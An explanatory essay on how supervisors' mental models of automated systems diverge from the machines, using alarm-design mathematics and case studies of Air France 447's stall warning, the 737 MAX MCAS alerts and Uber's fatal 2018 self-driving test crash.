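# Mismatched mental models between AI systems and their human supervisors, and the design of warnings

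## Mental models, error boundaries and what an alarm tells an operator

Much automation has a supervisor, or operator, who no longer does the task but is still responsible for it, and who must watch the system and step in when it fails. Pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch software that steers and brakes, clinicians watch risk scores, and programmers watch AI agents that write code. Engineers give supervisors warnings, or alarms, which are signals meant to make a person notice a condition and act on it.

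A supervisor decides when to step in based on a rough idea of how the system works. If that idea is wrong about what the system senses, computes or can detect about itself, the supervisor may trust the system at the wrong moment, misread a warning, or wait for a warning the system cannot give. Human factors researchers first studied such mismatches in process plants and cockpits, and new cases have since appeared in AI systems.

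### The model in the head and the machine opposite it

Psychologists call the supervisor's rough idea a mental model, meaning a person's working picture of how a system operates, which the person uses to predict what it will do and when it will fail. Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that thinking involves "small-scale models" of reality, and Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, remarked in 1971 that nobody carries a city or a government in his head, only selected concepts and relationships that stand for it. Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a psychological theory in the early 1980s, and Donald Norman applied it in the same decade to the machines people use. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), which reviews this history, cites Norman's description of the typical model. It has large gaps, shortcuts and much uncertainty, and it may include superstition.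 Norman's example is the person who presses a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary, a harmless habit that nothing corrects because the sums come out right.

Norman also distinguished four easily confused things: the system itself, the engineer's model of it (the design documents), the user's mental model, and the researcher's model of the user's model. Designers base warnings on the engineer's model, but supervisors interpret them using their own. The researcher's model matters whenever somebody claims to know what a pilot or a driver believed. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from what people do, which also depends on workload, stress and fatigue, or from what people say about themselves, which is not fully reliable. Asking a question can also change the person's mental model by drawing attention to something they had never considered.

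The machine that a supervisor's mental model represents can be described without assuming that it has a mind. It has sensors that register some things and not others, and internal states, such as an autopilot's current mode. It computes scores, such as how likely it is that a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. It may also run self-checks, which compare its own signals with what they should look like. A self-check covers only the faults that a designer thought of and found a way to measure. A system can therefore be in a failure state, meaning that it can't do its task as the supervisor expects, without producing a warning. This is called a silent failure.

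### Four kinds of mismatch

A mismatch matters for safety when the supervisor's mental model differs from the machine in a way that changes what the supervisor should do. It helps to sort mismatches by which part of the machine the supervisor misunderstands.

- Sensing, or what the system perceives: a driver sees a stopped fire truck ahead and assumes that the car has registered it too, when the car's software tracks mainly moving objects.
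- State, or what mode the system is in: a pilot expects the autopilot to respect a programmed altitude, when it is in a descent mode that ignores such constraints.
- Limits, or where the system fails: a user expects a classifier to recognise huskies anywhere, when it has learned to go by the snow on the ground.
- Meaning, or what an output stands for: a pilot reads a number on a display as an angle of descent, when in the current mode it is a vertical speed.

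The four categories can overlap. A pilot who misreads the number has usually lost track of the display's mode as well, so one slip counts under both state and meaning. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one kind of error does little for another. For example, the driver would not have learned anything about fire trucks from a brighter mode indicator.

The fire truck and the husky come from *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2018), a position paper from Microsoft Research. The paper claims that people and AI systems perceive different parts of the world, and that people assume the system perceives what they do. Each can perceive things the other misses. In 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers reported that the devices were laughing unprompted, and Amazon traced the laughter to the devices registering the command "Alexa, laugh" in rooms that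 seemed quiet. Researchers have also controlled voice assistants with ultrasound, which people cannot hear. In such cases the supervisor cannot work out what triggered the system, because the supervisor never perceived the input.

Amershi and colleagues propose building communication on what both the person and the machine can perceive. A tumour detector can lay a heatmap over the slide that the pathologist is already looking at. A car with laser sensors can highlight the objects it has detected on a picture of the road, and a driver who sees no highlight around the fire truck learns in time to brake that the car has not detected it. They cite a simulated pairing of a human expert and a machine on breast cancer slides in which the human error rate fell by as much as 85%, provided the pair could always tell whose answer to follow. Knowing whose answer to follow is nearly the whole problem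 of supervision, so the figure is better read as the potential gain than as an achieved result. They also concede that checking takes time, which a pathologist has and a driver taking over at speed does not.

The error boundary of an AI system separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Supervisors can learn where this boundary lies by watching the system succeed and fail, as experiments with artificial tasks have confirmed. But the boundary can move when the developer retrains the model. Amershi and colleagues describe how the new version can make fewer mistakes overall but fail on some cases the old version got right, which are the cases the user has stopped checking. The person and system together may then do worse, even though the system alone has improved. An update that only removes errors still leaves users distrusting the system in cases it now handles correctly.

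### Why supervising makes the problem worse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that supervisors will not correct their mental models of a system through long experience with it. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the hardest of them is taking over when something has gone wrong.

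Taking over needs skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator changes a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and will then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in within seconds has no time to do this.

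Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system is not working. The operator won't if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making him write a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers installed it to decide faster than he does and to weigh more variables. He can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is hard to see why his judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough for the original task.

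Automation can also hide evidence of a fault. A controller that holds a tank's level steady by gradually opening the inlet conceals a leak until the inlet is fully open and the level suddenly drops. Bainbridge thinks supervised machines should not degrade gracefully, though people admire this in human workers, and writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Her other proposals include alarms on alarms, a period of manual control in each shift and regular simulator practice. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

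Bainbridge reasons mostly from other people's studies, and some of the details are dated, but the core of the argument has lasted well. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has adopted much the same position in a design standard, that users cannot sustain awareness of a system's state passively and need meaningful work to do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to Bainbridge's own profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, even though few of its solutions would work without people who adapt.

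The best evidence that supervisors' mental models are wrong in ways that matter comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots using the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff through landing. The system has many modes, and the same action does different things in different modes. It can also change mode without any instruction, for example when the plane reaches a programmed altitude. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Engineers can find some of its causes by formally analyzing a design.

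Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. A mode called open descent sets the engines to idle, holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose, and disregards programmed altitude constraints. Pilots could activate it in at least three ways. One was indirect and contributed to the crash: selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. On Sarter and Woods's reading, the pilot did not know he was within the 200 feet, so he did not expect the mode to change and had no reason to check the display. The crew realized what had happened only ten seconds before impact, when the engines were at idle and there was too little time to recover.

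Their simulator study shows that this was not a personal failing. Twenty airline pilots, fourteen with experience on the aircraft type and six finishing their training for it, flew an hour's route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how he would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle controls the thrust and will push the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the twenty left that step out, and only three of them saw the omission when prompted. Of the four who got it right, one could not say why the step was necessary and was only following what he took to be standard procedure. The pilots answered verbally, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand just in case, so the count measures their mental models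 more directly than it predicts what they would do on a runway. It is still a poor result for a procedure that pilots need in a hurry. Some pilots who missed the step could describe the correct modes in the debriefing, so they knew the relevant fact but had not applied it when they needed it.

Sarter and Woods blame two things for this, "buggy mental models" and displays that make the automation's status hard to read. A later paper, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), describes the typical result, the automation surprise, in which a crew finds the automatic system doing something unexpected or failing to do something expected. Surprises are most likely, they find, when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing or will do next is weak. Their most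 useful finding for warning design is that crews generally did not discover the misunderstanding from the displays, even where the displays contained the relevant data, but when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the aircraft is already off its intended path, and there may be little time to recover.

### An alarm is a threshold on evidence

If supervisors cannot watch continuously and do not reliably read status displays, they depend heavily on alarms. The simplest alarm computes a number from its inputs and sounds when the number crosses a threshold. That number is only evidence of a fault, so the alarm can sound when there is no fault or stay silent when there is one. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, names the four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm when there is a fault, a miss is a fault with no alarm,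 a false alarm is an alarm with no fault, and a correct rejection is silence when there is no fault.

Designers choose where to put the line. A lower line catches more faults and produces more false alarms, a higher one does the reverse, and only better evidence improves both at once. How often the alarm is right when it sounds is a separate quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on the detection rate $h$, on the false-alarm rate $f$ and on the base rate $b$, the fraction of occasions on which there really is a fault:

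$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Take an alarm that detects 90% of faults and sounds on 5% of the occasions when there is none, and suppose that faults are present 1% of the time. In 10,000 occasions this happens:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Alarm silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. The detector is respectable, but faults are so rare that false alarms in 5% of the fault-free cases far outnumber correct alarms in 90% of the faulty ones. If faults were present 10% of the time, the same detector with the same settings would be right in two alarms out of three.

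Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts the PPV only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% while keeping detection at 90% would lift it to 48%, but that takes a better detector. If the designer only raises the alarm threshold, the system also misses more faults. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for faults and one for normal operation, as textbooks usually assume, a threshold high enough to bring false alarms down to 1% also brings detection down to about 73%. The PPV rises to 42%, and the number of missed faults rises from 10 to 27 in every hundred.

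An operator can also misunderstand what the alarm means. "Ninety per cent detection, five per cent false alarms" describes the example accurately, but an operator could easily take it to mean that 95% of alarms are right, when the true figure is 15%. After a few weeks the operator will have noticed that most alarms come to nothing, and may conclude that the device is broken. It is working as described, and ignoring it could be a mistake. At 15%, the operator checks six and a half alarms for each fault found, which is worthwhile if missing a fault would be worse than making six and a half checks. An operator whose mental model includes the base rate can reason this way.

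### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that people can trust an alarm in two separate ways: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means not acting while it is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes a rational operator whose compliance depends on the PPV and whose reliance depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct (99.9% in the table above). For such an operator, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should do the opposite.

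Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge below it. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that signaled each failure. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

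The experiment measured reliance by the joystick error in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who relies on the aid has no reason to look at the gauge during those seconds and can attend to the ball. Neither aid ever missed a failure, so students could fully trust the silence of either one. If false alarms affected only compliance, students with the false-alarm-prone aid should therefore have tracked the ball as well as students with the perfect aid. They tracked it clearly worse, because the false alarms had driven them to check the gauge even while the aid was silent.

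They also became worse at detecting failures on the gauge itself. On the usual index of sensitivity, where higher is better, students without an aid scored 3.03, those with the miss-prone aid 2.61, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 2.04, even though that aid caught every failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms hurt both compliance and reliance, while misses appear to hurt only reliance.

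With only about eight students in each group, the difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids (243 against 182 units) could be chance. The analysis also left out one student in the miss-prone group for very poor tracking, which makes that group's tracking look better. Failures occurred in half the trials, so even the false-alarm-prone aid was right in 56% of its alarms, a far higher rate than that of the alarm in the table.

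Wiczorek and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image. Changing how often the green cue was right, between 75% and 95%, had no detectable effect on what students did after a red cue, but changing how often the red cue was right had a large effect on how they treated the green one. When red was right 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on green, although green was right 90% of the time. These results fit badly with the explanation that false alarms stand out more than misses, because both cues were equally visible and students learned after every image whether they had been right. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested a different idea, that people side with an aid whose leaning matches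 their own, and found no such tendency. Some other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little, so the asymmetry may be a matter of degree. The evidence is firmer that false alarms reduce people's trust in an aid when it gives no alarm.

### Reading a silent alarm

All of these experiments rightly treat silence as something people respond to, because an operator spends most of a shift with no alarm sounding. The panel may be quiet because there is no fault, because the evidence of a fault has not reached the alarm threshold, because the sensors do not register that kind of fault, because nobody built an alarm for it, or because the alarm has stopped working. The panel looks the same in each case, so whatever the operator concludes has to come from their mental model.

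In the laboratory, the experimenters told the students in the miss-prone group that their aid would miss failures, so the students watched the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed. But an operator who hasn't been told this, and whose alarm has worked well for a year, has good reason to rely on it.

In the table, when a working alarm is silent, there is about a 1 in 940 chance that a fault is present. If the alarm has failed, its silence carries no information and the chance returns to the base rate of 1 in 100, more than nine times as high, though the panel looks the same. Bainbridge's alarm on the alarm would catch some of these failures, but it will also be silent nearly all the time, and the operator has to decide what that silence means.

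## Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped when its data became invalid

An alarm can also stop because a computer has rejected the measurements behind it. This happened on 1 June 2009 aboard Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, then came back after a pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall.

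The A330's stall warning is rule-based and uses no machine learning. It makes a good first case because its logic is fully documented, which is rarely true of a learned system, and because both flight recorders survived. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, could therefore line up the rule, the audible warning and the pilots' inputs almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

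### From blocked probes to a stall

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge, with the less experienced one flying. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

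The computers detected the problem at once. They normally use the median of three measured speeds, discard one that differs too much from the others, and reject the remaining two if those also disagree. They also check for a sudden fall in the speed they are using. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. Alternate law removes that limit and leaves only a stall warning.

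A wing stalls when its angle of attack is so large that increasing it further reduces lift. The pilot flying took manual control and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds", mentioned alternate law, noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. According to the BEA's simulation, if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

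The left-hand speed display was correct again by 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again, and the aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, and about three seconds later the warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds. The aircraft was then at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

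### The 60-knot rule

In alternate law, the warning works as follows:

1. Three sensors measure the angle of attack.
2. A computer takes the highest valid value and compares it with a threshold, which depends on the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound).
3. If the value is above the threshold, a voice calls "stall, stall", a cricket-like sound follows and a warning light comes on.
4. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat all three angles of attack as invalid. No valid value is left to compare, so the warning stays off.

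The last step is meant to prevent false warnings at very low speed, when there can be too little airflow for an angle-of-attack sensor to give a proper reading. But an A330 cannot fly at 60 knots. If it measures less than that at 35,000 feet, either the probes have failed or the aircraft is moving through the air at such a steep angle that its forward-facing tubes no longer measure speed properly. This step turns the stall warning off in both emergencies.

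The table shows what the warning did during the accident. The last column gives what a pilot could reasonably infer from the sound, because nobody knows what these pilots thought.

| Time | System state | Stall warning | Natural inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Probes iced; angle of attack valid and just above the threshold | Two bursts, each under a second | A glitch caused by the lost speeds |
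| 2:10:51 to about 2:11:45 | Angle of attack valid, above the threshold and rising | Continuous | The aircraft is stalling, or the glitch is back |
| From about 2:11:45 | Measured speeds too low; angle of attack treated as invalid | Silent | The danger is over, so keep doing the same thing |
| Soon after 2:12:17 | Nose lowered; speeds and angle of attack valid again | Sounding | Lowering the nose is causing a stall |

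The warning therefore gave the wrong feedback about the pilot's action. Lowering the nose reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speeds. The computers then accepted the angle-of-attack values again, found them far above the threshold and restarted the warning. A pilot who trusted it would have concluded that he had made things worse. The angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees whenever its measured value was valid, so the aircraft was stalled whether or not the warning was sounding.

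The association was irregular. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA connects only two of those restarts with a particular stick input, which the English translation calls "pitch-up". A pilot trying to learn from the sound would have heard a confusing series of starts and stops as well as the misleading one in the table.

Bad data had also cut the warning short at the beginning, but in a different way. The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning is lower at high Mach numbers, and in cruise at Mach 0.8 the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below it. When ice blocked all three probes, the calculated Mach numbers fell sharply and the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. The BEA thinks this is probably why the first warnings lasted only a moment. With correct data, the second burst would have continued until about 2:10:15, and the warning would have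 sounded again two seconds later. Instead, the pilots heard two short bursts of a genuine warning, which sounded like an electrical fault.

### Why the crew did not respond

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news summary of the investigation, notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the vibration that accompanies a stall, or the stall itself. One explanation in the BEA report is that they may not have registered the warning. Research on alarms has found that operators can ignore sounds that are harsh, rare and unreliable, especially under a heavy workload. When sight and hearing conflict, people tend to favour sight, and flying on instruments is mostly visual work. A brain-recording study of a piloting task had similar findings. It is therefore plausible that the pilots missed a loud alarm for 54 seconds, but a cockpit recording can't confirm this because it shows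 only that the alarm sounded.

The crew may also have heard the stall warning and not believed it. The BEA reviewed crew reports from seventeen similar incidents. Those crews noticed the warning, but it surprised them, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation. Airbus had given them some reason to think so. A bulletin it issued in 2004 listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of wrong speed or altitude data. This was misleading for iced probes, because they lower the Mach reading, which raises the warning's threshold and makes it less likely to sound. The BEA also examined nine earlier cases in which the warning had sounded, and found that it had worked as designed, since cruise speed, alternate law and turbulence could explain all of them.

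The displays did little to support the stall warning. The A330 does not show pilots the angle of attack directly, and the marker for the stall-warning speed disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows which way to steer, was misleading. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and returned automatically when two speeds agreed again. Before the failure they had been set to hold altitude, but for nearly all of the 54 seconds they were in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Uncommanded mode changes like this produce automation surprises. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither pilot did so.

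The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA found that pilots consider overspeed a serious danger, partly because of training based on older aircraft. At a 2008 training symposium, Airbus had said that crews could confuse a low-speed stall with high-speed vibration, but did not add that its fly-by-wire aircraft do not suffer from high-speed vibration. About two seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the aircraft started to vibrate, probably because of the stall. Around the same time, an arrow on the speed display may have indicated that the aircraft was accelerating. A pilot who believed he was in an overspeed would raise the nose and reduce thrust. The thrust levers were at idle by 2:12:02, which is consistent with that belief but does not establish why the pilot flying moved them.

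Another crew might not have crashed. In thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on the A330 and A340, the BEA found no sign that anyone had applied the airspeed procedure, but every aircraft stayed within its safe flight limits. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots of an A330 pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA therefore considers the first nose-up input on flight 447 an understandable reaction to surprise, amplified by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but finds it much harder to explain why the input continued.

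### Training, displays and recommendations

All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year or so. In Air France's exercise, the three speed sources went wrong together, so no alarm appeared and the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. They practised at low altitude and knew what was coming. On flight 447, the failure began with a loud autopilot alarm in the middle of the night, and the crew focused on the disconnection rather than the speeds.

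The pilots' stall training did not match the real situation either. Instructors demonstrated the approach to a stall at low altitude when pilots first qualified on the smaller A320, but did not cover it again when the pilots moved to the A330 or in recurrent training. Simulators could not reproduce a fully developed stall because no flight-test data existed for one. The procedure called for pilots to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, but the pilot flying only applied full thrust. According to Airbus's training manual, the aircraft's protections also made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. This is true only while the protections are working, and pilots trained on this assumption had little preparation for alternate law.

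The BEA made 41 recommendations. According to the magazine Flying, they included more realistic training, better simulators, better instrument information and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. The last concerns the 60-knot rule.

The BEA also asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for the crew when a check in the flight control computers detects a problem like the one on Flight 447. The cockpit's message screen showed the consequences of the failure one after another, such as the loss of the autopilot, but the crew had to work out the cause. The computers had much more specific information. Within about a second of the first speed drop, a check labelled "PITOT PROBE" had triggered the change of control law. Investigators of a 1996 Boeing 757 crash, which also followed a blocked probe, had already recommended a specific warning for unreliable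 airspeed. The BEA's recommendation was closed in 2019 with the regulator's response rated "partially adequate", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A message naming the airspeed failure would have reached the pilots some 45 seconds before the continuous stall warning, when they could still have recovered by holding a normal attitude and thrust.

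### How far the rule is to blame

The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall. The warning had sounded continuously and correctly for 54 seconds before the rule took effect, while the pilot flying kept the nose up. The BEA's six-step summary of the accident, which runs from the inconsistent speeds to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall, does not include the logic of the warning.

Afterwards, the rule made the best remaining clue, the stall warning, unreliable for the last two and three-quarter minutes of the flight. This mattered most for the captain, who entered the cockpit as the warning stopped. He had not seen the climb and had to work out what was happening from what he found there. Any claim that he would have recognised a stall if the warning had continued is speculation. So is any claim that the aircraft could still have recovered, since the BEA could simulate its behaviour only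 up to 2:10:54, when it left the range for which test data existed. There is also no evidence that the pilots drew the false inferences in the table. The rule would have misled them if they were listening to the warning, but they may not have been.

There was good reason to discard doubtful measurements, but the rule produced the same output, silence, for "no stall" and "no usable data". The computer could have kept a warning on until it received a valid angle of attack below the threshold, though a false warning could then also persist if the sensors failed while it was sounding. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would avoid this, but would add a line to a crowded screen. Either would have been better than silence, which a pilot could take to mean that the stall had ended.

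### The 737 MAX: one bad sensor, several alerts

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the computers accepted bad data. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, both shortly after takeoff, and 346 people died. On each aircraft the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a falsely high reading, about 20 degrees above the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian flight. That single error set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. It also activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when either sensor showed a high angle of attack. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The alerts indicated only symptoms, so the crew had to work out the common cause while struggling to control the aircraft. The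 NTSB compares this with flight 447, where the crew also faced a series of messages that did not lead them to the right procedure.

Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, but in the simulator it moved the stabilizer, the surface that MCAS controls, without reproducing the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but did not have to deal with the shaking column or the disagreement alerts. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that airline pilots would recognise the problem and counter it immediately, and it rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that these assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts. It found that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on either accident flight, or on the previous Lion Air flight, whose crew had the same fault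 and landed safely. The NTSB used preliminary accident reports and examined the certification process; its chairman said that it did not analyze the pilots' actions. The board recommended that manufacturers assess pilots' responses with all the alerts that a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop methods for checking such assumptions before it certifies an aircraft.

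## Uber's 2018 test-car crash: uncertainty that never reached the safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The sensors worked in the Tempe crash, unlike on flight 447 and the 737 MAX, where the accidents began with faulty sensor readings. The software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Its only alert about the danger came 0.2 seconds before impact.

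### Five seconds of changing labels

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, gives the same sequence. Some accounts still use the preliminary figures of about 6 seconds and 1.3 seconds from Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The final report replaced them with 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

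| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
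| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; braking suppressed, no alert |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppression ends; audible alert and planned gradual slowdown |
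| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Driver takes the steering wheel |

To predict an object's path, the software first gave the object a label, which usually came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it.

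When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history. With only one position to work from, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal led the software to predict, wrongly, that Herzberg would travel up the left lane with the traffic. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

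The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" throughout. Herzberg might have survived either weakness alone, but together they kept the software from recognising the danger until she was already in front of the car.

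### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited the software's deceleration to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

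Uber told the NTSB that it added this suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That fear was reasonable, since the fleet had already had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the report does not give the number that followed hard braking.

The report gives no separate reason for not alerting the driver during that second, but the design suggests one. Uber expected her to intervene in real emergencies and not in response to the software's mistakes, so she was the independent check on a detector that Uber did not fully trust. An alert at every suppression would have passed all the detector's false alarms to her, and people who hear many false alarms stop responding. But she could check the detector only if she was looking at the road, and the system did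 nothing to prompt her to look up.

The lost second probably mattered less than the late recognition. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, longer than the time left. A rough calculation suggests that braking this way from the start would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Without Uber's limits, the Volvo braking at full power could on paper have stopped in about 68 of the remaining 73 or so feet, but only if the brakes had acted instantly.

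### What the safety driver could know

Everything looked normal from the driver's seat. The car stayed in its lane at about 45 mph and then slowed slightly for a right turn on its planned route. A tablet in the centre of the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, but not the changing labels or the predicted paths.

The software did have alerts for other problems, such as a sensor failure or the end of the mapped area. One sounded about 19 minutes before the crash, and the driver took control three seconds later. No evidence shows that she took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, although someone with this experience could reasonably have done so. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

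However, knowing about those limitations in general would not have helped her recognize when the software was failing, for example when it was misclassifying a pedestrian.

### The driver's attention

The NTSB gave a simpler explanation. It determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and she looked up about 1 second before impact.

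Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the safety driver told investigators she had been monitoring the self-driving system, not a phone. The tablet's records showed no taps or prompts at that time, and the streaming records make her account hard to believe. Even if her account were true, the tablet would have shown her nothing about Herzberg.

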